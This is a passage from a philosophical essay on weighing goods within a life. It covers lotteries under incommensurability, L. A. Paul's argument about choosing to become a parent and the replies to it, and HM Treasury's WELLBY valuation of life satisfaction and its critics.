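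The principle does conflict with averaging. Lederman's example is about apples and oranges, but the same numbers work for the goods in a life. Suppose a woman can toss a coin that will give her 4 more units of achievement and 2 fewer of friendship if it lands heads, or 2 fewer of achievement and 4 more of friendship if it lands tails. Suppose also that she thinks it reasonable to give friendship anything from a third to three times the weight of achievement. Neither result is better than her present life at every one of those weights. But the gamble's average score is higher than her present life's at all of them, because on average she gains one unit of each good.

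Lederman points out that if she takes the gamble, she will get one of the two outcomes rather than their average, and she prefers neither to staying as she is. He explores a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence, the standard axiom that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when we mix each with the same chance of some third prospect. He proves that such a theory is consistent, and that Negative Dominance is compatible with stochastic dominance.

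### Artists and bankers

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against incommensurability itself. They suppose that an artist's life and a banker's are incommensurable (their word is "incomparable"). Two people will get their careers from one of these lotteries.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
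| Lottery 2, first person | Slightly better artist's life | Banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | Slightly better artist's life | Banker |

Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2, so that lottery is better for both of them. Under the principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better prospects, by the standard of stochastic dominance, and gives everyone else equally good prospects.

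Lottery 1 is certain to produce one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 will produce either two artists or two bankers. If the two lives can't be ranked, it seems that neither two artists nor two bankers can be better than one of each, even if the artists' lives are slightly improved. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is then not better than Lottery 1. So the two principles contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears if all lives can be ranked.

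The example involves two people, but it bears on trade-offs within one life because its conclusion is that an artist's life and a banker's can't be incommensurable for the person living them. The argument needs further assumptions. One is that if the two lives are incommensurable for a person, so are two outcomes that differ only in which of these lives that person has. Tarsney and colleagues find this hard to deny.

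Someone who believes in incommensurable lives could reject Personal Good, as Tarsney and colleagues report that Bader would. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject it, since the principle can favour a lottery that is sure to leave one person better off than another. It is also unclear that a mere chance of a good life benefits someone whose life then goes badly. But neither reason concerns incommensurability, and the egalitarian reason helps little here, because Lottery 2 is the lottery certain to give both people the same kind of life.

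They think it more natural to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker version: one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 satisfies this condition, though which of its outcomes is better depends on how we complete the ranking. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, two improved artists are better than one of each. If the banker's life is better, two bankers are better than one of each.

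The weaker principle fits both the view that gaps are vagueness and the use of a range of weights. It allows the gamble on achievement and friendship to be better than staying put, since heads is an improvement whenever friendship's weight is below 2 and tails is an improvement whenever it is above one half. The drawback is that a woman could be required to take this gamble while knowing that she would not prefer either result to her current life.

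Tarsney and colleagues also mention a reason to distrust the whole argument. Whether an artist's life is better for someone than a banker's seems a more basic question than how to rank lotteries over such lives, so if the two lives really are incommensurable, principles about lotteries have to accommodate this. They also show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if every life can be ranked. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions that don't depend on incommensurable lives, which makes it easier for someone who believes in such lives to accept another exception.

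## Becoming a parent: choosing a life whose value cannot be known beforehand

In the choices so far, the woman knew what each job would bring her, or at least the odds. Someone deciding whether to have a first child may know much less. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally choose whether to have a child based on what they think it would be like.

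Her best-known example, from her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, is the choice of whether to become a vampire. In it, your friends have already become vampires and say they are happy. One neighbour, once a vegetarian who practised Buddhism and yoga, was bitten against her will and now loves being a vampire. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you may care about different things.

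### Missing scores and changing weights

An experience can transform someone in two separate ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, people transform epistemically when they learn what an experience is like and could only have learned it by having the experience. They transform personally when their core preferences or life goals change. A first taste of Vegemite, the salty Australian spread, usually transforms people only epistemically, but Paul thinks that having a first child transforms most people in both ways.

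The two kinds of transformation affect different parts of a weighing. Suppose a childless woman's life scores 7 for achievement, 6 for friendship and 5 for pleasure. A child would lower her achievement to 5 and her friendship to 4, but would add a further good, life with her own child. Call the amount of that good *c* and its weight *w*, and give everything else a weight of 1:

*childless life = 7 + 6 + 5 = 18*

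*life as a parent = 5 + 4 + 5 + (w × c) = 14 + wc*

Having the child makes her life better if *wc* is more than 4. If Paul is right, the woman can't know *c* until she has the child. Having the child may also change *w*. Suppose *c* is 3. With a weight of 1, her life as a parent scores 17 and she is better off without a child. If parenthood raises the weight to 2, the same life scores 20.

Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, says he has seen the second kind of change in people he knows, who liked their friends as much as before but came to value time with their new child more. He had been trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt.

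### Paul's argument

In ordinary expected-value reasoning, a person chooses the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Paul argues that a prospective parent can't do this:

1. Choosing rationally in this way requires at least approximate values for the outcomes.
2. People deciding whether to have a child usually care most about what it would be like for them, so the value of having one depends largely on what it would be like.
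3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before they have one.
4. So a childless person can't know the value of becoming a parent, even roughly.
5. So choosing either way on the basis of what it would be like is not rational.

The third step relies on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves the room. Paul adds that Mary also couldn't have told beforehand whether red would delight or terrify her. Paul thinks a first child is new in the same way. Nothing in a childless person's life closely resembles carrying, giving birth to and holding one's own baby, and looking after a niece does not bring the same hormonal changes.

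Paul doesn't claim that it is wrong to have children, or that parents can't be happy with their choice. A prospective parent might guess the value of parenthood correctly, but only by luck. Paul admits that some implications of her argument are hard to accept. If someone can't have a child and is deeply sad because she believes that parenthood would have felt better than her present life, the argument implies that her sadness is not rational. Many people will take this as a reason to look for a mistake in the argument.

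Decision theorists have other rules for people who know very little, such as maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that using these rules also requires assigning values to the outcomes. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but she doesn't know how intense either experience would be. This reply seems too quick, because maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes. If she quite likes marmalade, she can tell that disgusting Vegemite would be worse, so by maximin she should choose the marmalade. Maximin is less help to a prospective parent, because it is not obvious whether the worst kind of parenthood is worse than the worst kind of childless life.

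### What other parents can tell her

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that nobody can know beforehand what a wholly new experience is like, but argue that people can still estimate its value. In one of their examples, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives people an extremely rare experience free of charge. Thousands of customers have tried it, and all of them valued it greatly. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has an excellent reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough to refuse to be tortured in exchange for a couple of dollars.

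Besides testimony, people can use evidence from how others behave, just as anyone can tell that a dog racing around a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. They can also draw on partly similar experiences. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children and doesn't mind the mess has some reason to expect that he would value parenthood, even if having a child of his own would be different.

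Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would affect far more than parenthood. If accepting a first date has even a small chance of leading to a child, calculating the date's expected value also requires a value for parenthood. We would then be unable to use expected-value reasoning for almost any decision.

The examples show that the fourth step does not follow from the third. But parents are not unanimous, as the customers of the Mystery Closet were. Pettigrew shows how a prospective parent could use mixed testimony. Suppose 10 per cent of parents give parenthood a value of 10, 60 per cent give it 3, and 30 per cent give it −12. If she has no reason to think she is unlike other parents, she can use these shares as probabilities:

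*(0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12) = −0.8*

If a childless life has a value of 0, she should stay childless. But if the shares were 15, 60 and 25 per cent, the total would be 0.3 and she should have a child. The answer can therefore depend on small differences that no survey is likely to measure reliably. The calculation also requires one parent's 10 to mean the same as another's.

Dougherty and colleagues agree that the evidence about parenthood is sparse and messy. They compare it with a puzzle from Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and you must say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Some philosophers think such evidence justifies only a range of probabilities, which could leave the two lives unranked, just as a range of admissible weights can. But Dougherty and colleagues point out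 that this problem has nothing to do with the experience being new.

A prospective parent can make a better prediction by looking at people like herself than by relying on averages. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, calls the facts needed for this "linking principles", because they connect what a person is like to how they will find an experience. For example, "supertasters", who have unusually many and sensitive taste buds, can predict that they will dislike Vegemite. Depression in a parent is linked to emotional and behavioural disorders in children, and parents of children with these disorders report more stress and lower well-being. A depressed person therefore has some reason to expect that having a child now would go badly for her.

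Sharadin thinks it is enough to know whether the experience will be positive or negative. He borrows from Paul the idea that what parenthood is like may matter so much that it outweighs everything else. But a childless life can also be good. In the example above, life with her child is good for the woman whenever *c* is above zero, but she is better off as a parent only if *wc* is above 4. To choose well, she needs to know whether parenthood would be better than the life she would have otherwise, and linking principles about stress or depression are only a first step toward knowing that.

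Paul had considered using statistics to decide. The surveys she cites found that parents with children at home were, on average, less satisfied with their lives than people without children, and that parents whose children had left home were about as satisfied as people who had never had any. Other results were more mixed, and one study found that fathers were more satisfied but mothers were not. These studies compare different people, many of whom chose whether to have children, so they can't show how having a child would affect any one of them.

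Paul's deeper objection is that choosing by statistics seems bizarre. She imagines Anne, who has always expected parenthood to make her miserable but has a child because, according to the statistics, it will make her better off. In her book, Paul calls such choices inauthentic because they ignore the person's own perspective. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in Anne's choice, since she changed her mind after learning something about how well parenthood would satisfy her own preferences. Pettigrew similarly distinguishes Anne from someone who follows society's moral norms because they lack the courage to follow their own. The statistics are evidence about Anne, whereas that person learns nothing about their own values from society's norms.

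They seem right about this, but "her own preferences" is ambiguous. The figures come from people who are already parents, so they indicate how well parenthood would satisfy the preferences Anne would have as a parent, which may not be the ones she has now. Better evidence would not remove this difficulty.

### Reasons that don't depend on how it feels

The second step of Paul's argument is also open to question. Fletcher and Hooker defend lists of goods on which friendship and achievement make a life better in themselves, not only through how they feel. If a close relationship with one's child is a good of this kind, a childless woman can know a lot about its value without knowing what it feels like. She may also have reasons to have a child that aren't about her own well-being. Paul observes that people used to have children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm.

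Paul accepts that people could choose rationally for reasons like these, but she thinks that what parenthood is like will probably far outweigh them. It is hard to see how she can know this, because a childless person who has no idea of the experience's value also has no idea whether it is large enough to outweigh anything. The obvious evidence that it is large is what parents say, and anyone who trusts them about that could also trust them about whether the experience is good.

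Paul proposes a way to choose when the value of an experience is unknown. Pettigrew calls it the Revelation Response. On this proposal, someone deciding whether to try durian, a fruit that some people love and others hate, should ask whether she values discovering its taste, whatever it turns out to be. A prospective parent should likewise ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. She can answer this in advance because her answer doesn't depend on whether the discovery would be pleasant.

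Pettigrew objects that considering only the value of discovery leaves out most of what matters. What parenthood is like still affects how good it would be for a prospective parent, and so do her long-term goals. If she may ignore all of that, she might as well ignore everything except the beauty of the outcome. A year in solitary confinement, another new experience that Dougherty and colleagues mention, would also be a discovery, but nobody thinks curiosity is a good enough reason to choose it. Paul can answer that we already know solitary confinement is terrible, but she would then be accepting that people can estimate the value of something they have never experienced.

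Someone who finds the other considerations evenly balanced could reasonably let curiosity decide. The proposal helps the woman in the example less, because she already knows that she would lose two units of achievement and two of friendship by having a child.

### Averaging past, present and future selves

Suppose the evidence persuades the woman that *c* would be 3. She still has to decide whether to use the weight of 1 that she gives it now or the weight of 2 that she would give it as a parent. Pettigrew's answer is to treat her as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and to average their values:

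*value of an option = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢ*

Here *s* is one way things might turn out, including how her values would develop, and *P(s)* is how likely she now thinks *s* is if she takes the option. *Uₛ,ᵢ* is the value that self *i* gives to the option in *s*. The selves' weights, *αₛ,ᵢ*, add up to 1.

Pettigrew averages the values of a prospective parent's different selves, but not their beliefs. All the selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if she uses the best evidence she has now. But a future self with different values could complain if only her present self's values counted.

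To keep the arithmetic simple, we can count only two selves, one now and one after the choice, and suppose that her values won't change if she stays childless. Both selves then rate the childless life 18. Her present self rates life as a parent 17, and the self she would become by having a child rates it 20.

| Weight of present self | Weight of future self | Life as a parent | Childless life |
|---|---|---|---|
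| 1 | 0 | 17 | 18 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 17.75 | 18 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 18.5 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 18 |

She should have the child if her present self has less than two-thirds of the weight. The table assumes that parenthood is certain to change her. If there were only an even chance of that, and her two selves had equal weight, having a child would be worth 18.5 if it changed her and 17 if it did not. The average is 17.75, which is less than the value of staying childless, so she should stay childless.

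The rule does better than asking only whether a parent would be glad afterwards. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have a different one. If she would be equally glad either way, her two possible future selves give her no reason to prefer one date to the other, so her present preference for a child without the risk decides the matter. By the rule, then, she should wait, which is surely correct.

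Averaging can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. In Pettigrew's simplest example, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. The film is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura would give the biopic 3 and the drama −5, and she is 75 per cent sure that it's a biopic. Noni would give the biopic −5 and the drama 3, and she is 75 per cent sure that it's a drama. Each expects a value of 1 from going, so the average is also 1 and they should go. But if we average their values for each kind of film, both films get −1, so they should stay at home. Pettigrew concedes that his rule for selves has a version of this technical problem, though he argues that he can solve it.

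### Who sets the weights of the selves

The table shows that the choice can depend entirely on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks rationality requires very little here, and that the few requirements he does find are closer to moral ones. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* presents the view as something like a duty to one's other selves. The future self deserves some weight because the decision affects her, and past selves may deserve some if the present self benefits from their sacrifices.

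Giving weight to past selves is controversial. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. On the same day, she receives an offer to join a band and a place at university. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to choose partly based on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and compares Blandine to a granddaughter who is deciding whether to go to university and whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education. It seems at least permissible for the granddaughter to take her grandmother's wishes into account.

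It can also be hard to tell whether someone's values have changed at all. Pettigrew describes two people who want a priest when they are dying. Bill is a lifelong atheist who is now terrified, and Brenda converted earlier, after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. He thinks Brenda's values have really changed, while Bill has kept his and is tempted to act against them. A new parent who hasn't slept for a month and wishes she had never had the baby might be in either position.

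Pettigrew suggests that people should give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to through sacrifice, shared memories and beliefs, or shared values. This favours staying as one is, because the more a child would change the woman's values, the less weight she would give to the person she would become as a parent. In the example, if the change led her to give that future self only a quarter of the weight, she would stay childless.

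Equal weights would avoid this bias, but Pettigrew doesn't think rationality demands them, because they could alienate her from her own decisions. That leaves the choice of weights to her present self, who is one of the parties to the disagreement, and her future self might well have chosen differently. Averaging the weights that each self proposed would raise the same problem, since someone would have to decide how much each proposal counts.

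### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed choices like these in "Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting" (2006). A person opts when she makes a big decision knowing that it will change her and that she can't undo it. Converting is a sharper break, in which she exchanges one outlook on life for another. Someone who drifts reaches an equally large change through small steps, without facing it as one big decision.

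Many people probably become parents by drifting. As Paul notes, before contraception was widely available, people often just ended up having a child. People can drift into careers too. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would frustrate her now. But she knows it would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. If she makes the choice knowingly, she has to decide how much that future self counts. If she takes a temporary job with the police and renews it each year, she may never face that question, because each renewal could suit the values she has by then.

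The one advantage of drifting is that she learns how the work feels before committing further. But the values she judges it by are changing too, so her contentment each time she continues is weaker evidence than it seems that she chose rightly at the start. Parenthood doesn't allow even this much of a trial, because nobody can have a child for a year and then decide whether to continue.

### Asking people before and after

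Surveys that follow the same people through a big change could test some of these claims. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and her collaborator Xie have been working on a study that surveys expectant parents before and after the birth. They want to see whether new parents, however well prepared, feel they learned something profound that they couldn't have learned any other way.

If most new parents feel this, it would support the third step of Paul's argument but not the fourth. Parents might learn something profound about what having a child is like and still have predicted fairly well how much they would value it. To test that, researchers would need to compare people's predictions during pregnancy with their later ratings. They would also need to ask the parents both times how much friendship, work and family matter to them. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether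 a high rating after the birth meant that parenthood had turned out better than expected or that the parents had started to weigh these goods differently.

We have some reason to be careful with what people say afterwards, since Levitt's coin-tossers often approved of a change before they were clearly any happier. The same doubt affects a common test for "nudges", which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. On this test, a nudge is legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that someone may approve only because the nudge changed their values, like the neighbour who now loves being a vampire. In a later paper, Pettigrew looks for a better test using his rule for averaging selves, which can also count the values the person had before the nudge. But anyone nudging a couple towards having a child would then need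 to know how much weight the couple give to their future selves as parents.

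## The UK Treasury's wellbeing guidance: life satisfaction as a common currency

Surveys that compare parents with childless people, or the same people before and after a big change, often rely on a single question. The UK's Office for National Statistics words it like this: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

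HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) assigns a monetary value to reported life satisfaction. It supplements the Green Book, the manual British officials use to compare the costs and benefits of public projects. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The recommended value is £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a scheme raises people's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, officials can count a benefit of £2,600 per person in each year.

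The guidance is for public projects, but a common unit would also be useful within one life. If a promotion, a friendship and an illness all change the same life satisfaction score, the woman choosing between a posting abroad and a job near home could compare the two jobs without first deciding how much friendship counts against achievement.

Some economists want life satisfaction to be the common currency for all government decisions. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) considers this proposal and the opposite view, that wellbeing has no common currency and officials should weigh each case separately. The Treasury chose to keep money as the currency and convert life satisfaction into it. Under its guidance, officials should use the WELLBY (a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale, for one person for one year) only when they have no established method, working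 market or observable real-world trade-offs to rely on. The WELLBY also suits lasting changes better than one-off pleasures such as a trip to the cinema.

### A price for one point

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from health. British officials already value a QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, which is a year without health problems, at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and HM Treasury assumed that someone indifferent between living and dying would answer 1. A healthy year is then worth seven points:

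*£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) ≈ £10,023*

The choice of 1 as the life satisfaction score at which people are indifferent between living and dying is partly guesswork. A small British study put that score at about 2, which would raise the price to £11,693. HM Treasury thought 2 was too high because many more people give answers of 2 or below than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, since people can have reasons to go on living, such as their children, even when their lives are going very badly for them.

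The higher estimate starts from income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara asked 282 people to make ten choices each between two options, and used the results to estimate how strongly income affects life satisfaction. His coefficient on the logarithm of income is 1.96, which means that doubling someone's income raises their life satisfaction by about 1.4 points. At average earnings of £30,673, the price of one point is

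*£30,673 ÷ 1.96 ≈ £15,649*

The price depends heavily on this coefficient. A study of Swedish lottery winners, which HM Treasury treats as the best evidence on the long-run effect of income, suggests a coefficient between 0.35 and 0.5. At 0.35, one point of life satisfaction for a year would be valued at about £80,000, more than the official value of a year of healthy life. HM Treasury rejected this figure mainly because it clashed with values already in use. It added that lottery winners don't have to choose between money and other goods, and that officials need to know what people would give up for a benefit, which may differ from how money affects them years later.

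The price is an odd compromise because both estimates ultimately rest on what people say they would pay or choose, while one reason to use life satisfaction data is that people often predict badly what will make them satisfied. HM Treasury grants that the long-run effect of income could be the "truer" one. The compromise matters more to an official comparing a counselling service with a new road than to someone comparing friendship with achievement, who can leave both in life satisfaction points without converting them to money.

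Officials have to update the price for inflation and for growth in income per head. State of Life, a consultancy, gives its own figure of £15,300 in *Social impact made simpler* (2024). In June 2026, a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she pointed to the 2021 document and to the new edition of the Green Book published that February. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines the social value of a project by all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the new edition also treats value for money as a balanced judgement that can't be made from a single headline number.

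### How coefficients become trade-off rates

To find out how many points something is worth, researchers use regression. They collect many people's life satisfaction scores along with facts about their lives, and look for the weights that best predict the scores:

*life satisfaction = constant + (b₁ × first feature) + (b₂ × second feature) + …*

Each coefficient *b* is the difference in life satisfaction that goes with one more unit of a feature when the other measured features stay the same. The model is a weighted sum whose weights come from survey answers instead of a philosopher's judgement. Dividing one coefficient by another gives a trade-off rate between the two features.

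HM Treasury reports coefficients for features of jobs in Europe, taken from a 2018 book by the economist Andrew Clark and colleagues. Three of these features are close to what the woman is deciding about.

| Feature of the job | Difference in life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| A lot of variety | +0.251 |
| Good opportunities for promotion | +0.248 |
| Often or always prevents her from giving time to family or partner | −0.489 |

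On these figures, variety makes up for only about half of the lost family time (0.251 ÷ 0.489 = 0.51). If the posting has all three features and the job near home has none of them, the posting leads by 0.01 points, or £130 a year. The standard errors of the separate coefficients range from 0.03 to 0.06, so this lead is too small to show which job is better for her.

With Fujiwara's coefficient for income, her income would have to rise by about 28 per cent to make up for the lost family time, but with the lowest Swedish coefficient it would have to quadruple.

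A coefficient may not measure the effect of a change in someone's life. People who are unhappy for other reasons may be more likely to say that work keeps them from their families, and HM Treasury has limited confidence in the exact values for job quality. The evidence on unemployment is stronger, partly because some of it comes from factory closures, where people's own unhappiness doesn't cause them to lose their jobs. In the UK, unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points beyond the effect of lost wages, which comes to £5,980 a year. The Scottish Government has used the same approach to value moving people into work.

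Taking such figures literally can lead to strange results. In another study that HM Treasury cites, moving from "occasionally" lonely to "hardly ever" lonely is associated with a gain of 0.7 points. By these figures, a woman who lost her job and became slightly less lonely would be better off, apart from the lost wages. Perhaps she would be, but it seems more likely that the loneliness figure also reflects other differences between lonely people and everyone else.

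### Whose judgement does the weighing

The main attraction of life satisfaction as a measure is that people set the weights themselves. Someone rating her own life can give friendship as much weight as she thinks it deserves, whereas the designers of the Human Development Index decided how health, schooling and income should combine. Clark and colleagues call life satisfaction "democratic" for this reason.

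*Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, illustrates the appeal of equating wellbeing with life satisfaction through the example of a struggling artist. Poverty and rejection make him miserable, but he thinks his life is going better than it would if he gave up painting to become an accountant. A hedonist has to say he would be better off as an accountant, but it seems odd to insist on this when he firmly disagrees.

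However, the coefficients don't preserve his judgement, because they are averages over thousands of people. HM Treasury notes that the effect of employment, for example, varies with personality, values, age and gender. Suppose that losing time with friends lowers life satisfaction by one point for half the population and has no effect on the other half. The coefficient is then −0.5, which is wrong for everyone. If the woman uses it to choose a job, she is applying the average person's weights to her own life rather than weighing the goods herself, as each respondent may have done.

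Respondents may also do little weighing, since they usually answer the question in less than thirty seconds. The philosopher Dan Haybron argues that few people have a settled idea of what matters to them and how to add it up, so any overall judgement must be largely arbitrary. The institute's paper replies that this is no problem if people are the authorities on their own lives, because they can then judge their lives however they like.

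That reply may save the theory that well-being consists in life satisfaction, but it does much less to support the trade-off rates. If a woman would have answered 7 after thinking about work and 8 after thinking about friends, we can't tell from either number how much she values one against the other. Someone who believes that a life of law and a life of music can't be ranked should expect this, since respondents are asked for a single number even if they have no complete ranking.

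Haybron's other objection is that being satisfied with a life means finding it good enough. People can be satisfied with lives they think are going badly, because things could be worse. The paper answers that the theory need not use "satisfied" in this sense, and can treat life satisfaction as a judgement of how well one's life is going. But the survey question uses the ordinary word. Two people might think their lives are going equally well and still give different numbers, because they disagree about how much to expect.

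The paper calls its own objection automaximisation. If a person's life goes exactly as well as she judges it to be going, she can make it go perfectly just by judging that it does. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, who defends a life satisfaction theory, requires the judgement to be informed and autonomous, so a man who is happy only because he doesn't know his partner is unfaithful is not doing well. This requirement does little to answer the objection, since a well-informed person who has thought for herself could still decide to rate her life 10 because Paris is the capital of France.

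A defender could say that a number picked for this purpose isn't a sincere evaluation. That seems right to me, but it creates a problem for the defender. A sincere evaluation presumably has to respond to something about the life, such as its friendships or achievements. If so, these things were already making the life better, and the judgement is evidence of how well it is going. Animals raise a similar problem. A dog in pain is badly off even though it has never formed a view of its life as a whole, so at least some of what is good or bad for a creature can't depend on such a view.

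### Moods, adaptation and uneven steps

Even if life satisfaction is only evidence of how well a life is going, passing moods may distort it. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People called on sunny days reported higher life satisfaction, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew attention to the weather. But in 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans. Passing moods mostly cancel out in large samples, although they can still matter a lot when one person consults her own answer on one day.

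Adaptation is harder to deal with because it doesn't cancel out. HM Treasury cites evidence that people adapt to promotion, divorce and regular medical treatment, but not to unemployment or noise. Adaptation therefore affects how much each good counts over a whole life. Suppose the gain from better promotion prospects disappears after two years, but the loss of family time never fades. Over ten years, the first adds about 0.5 WELLBYs (2 × 0.248) and the second takes away about 4.9 (10 × 0.489). The woman would have good reason to consider this, since people excited about a promotion rarely think about how they will feel in the third year.

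But a rating can recover in two ways. Someone who has lost the use of her legs may find new pleasures and projects that improve her life, or she may come to expect less and give a worse life the same rating as before. The WELLBY counts both as full recovery. The institute's paper describes someone who was very satisfied as a hard-partying student and later, with more puritanical values, concludes that those years went badly. A survey would have recorded the student's answer and not the later one, although the principle of respecting a person's own judgement doesn't settle which of the two to respect.

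HM Treasury assumes that moving from 3 to 4 in life satisfaction is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged assumptions of this kind in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). People who choose a higher number report being happier, but not how much happier.

Suppose the posting would give the woman a life satisfaction of 10 in half her years and 3 in the other half, while the job near home would give her 7 every year.

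| | Average score | Average if each score's true value is its square |
|---|---|---|
| Posting abroad | 6.5 | 54.5 |
| Job near home | 7 | 49 |

Squaring the scores keeps them in the same order but makes the steps larger near the top, which reverses the ranking. We can't tell from the answers which column is right. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and found that they could reverse the standard results in every one with transformations they considered plausible. If they are right, Levitt's finding that coin-tossers gained about two points from a big change also depends on an assumption about the scale.

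Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied with evidence about behaviour in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022). They used surveys that followed about 700,000 people in Germany, Britain and Australia over several decades. People who gave lower ratings to their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods were more likely to leave them later. Each point lower on the scale went with roughly the same rise in the chance of leaving. A single rating predicted behaviour better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

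The ratings therefore carry real information. But the straight line connects ratings with actions, and equal steps in how likely people are to act need not be equal steps in well-being. People might become much more likely to leave as things get really bad, and also use the bottom of the scale in a way that hides this. The two distortions could then cancel out and produce a straight line. That would be quite a coincidence, so Kaiser and Oswald's evidence counts in favour of roughly equal steps but doesn't prove that they are equal.

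Other researchers have studied how distorted the scale would have to be to reverse a result. Using German data, Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik found in 2020 that for almost all of the standard variables they studied, a reversal was either impossible or required people to use the scale in an implausible way. In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used the time people took to answer as a clue to how close they were to choosing a different category. They rejected the usual statistical assumptions in some cases, but their results mostly agreed in direction with those of the usual models.

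Claims about the direction of an effect are therefore more secure than trade-off rates. Unemployment can be bad for people on any reasonable reading of the scale, but exactly how bad it is compared with loneliness depends on the size of the steps between scores. If each score's true value is its square, a one-point rise from 7 is worth 15 and a one-point rise from 3 is worth 7. A good that mainly helps people who are already satisfied would then deserve about twice the weight its coefficient suggests, compared with one that helps people near the bottom.

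People may also differ in how they use the scale. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper by giving about 3,350 people "calibration questions", which should have the same answer for everyone. The answers differed substantially and varied with age, sex and other characteristics, and correcting for this changed some standard results. Comparing one woman's answers over time avoids part of the problem, as long as a large change in her life doesn't also change what she means by a 7.

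### When ratings and preferences disagree

The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects that life satisfaction doesn't respect people's preferences, even though it is supposed to leave the judgement to them. For example, two women, Anna and Beth, might have the same preferences about how to live. Anna earns £40,000 and has few friends, while Beth earns £35,000 and has many. Both would rather have Beth's life. But Anna rates her life 8 because she expects little, and Beth rates hers 6 because she expects a great deal. Measured by life satisfaction, Anna is better off.

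Fleurbaey's alternative is equivalent income. We fix a reference level for everything other than income, such as good health and plenty of friends, and ask what income at that level a person would find exactly as good as her present life:

*(equivalent income, reference levels) is as good for her as (actual income, actual circumstances)*

If Anna would be indifferent between her present life and one with many friends and an income of £28,000, her equivalent income is £28,000. Beth already has many friends, so her equivalent income is £35,000, and the measure ranks her life above Anna's, as both women do. What they expect from life doesn't affect the ranking unless it changes what they prefer.

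The method requires choosing reference levels, and this choice can affect who comes out ahead when people's preferences differ. Good health is a natural reference level, but friendship and achievement have no equally obvious one. The method also assumes that Anna can name the income that would leave her indifferent. If she can't, because she regards a range of weights as reasonable, her equivalent income may be anything from £24,000 to £32,000. Beth is still ahead, but a woman on £30,000 with many friends would be neither clearly ahead of Anna nor clearly behind her.

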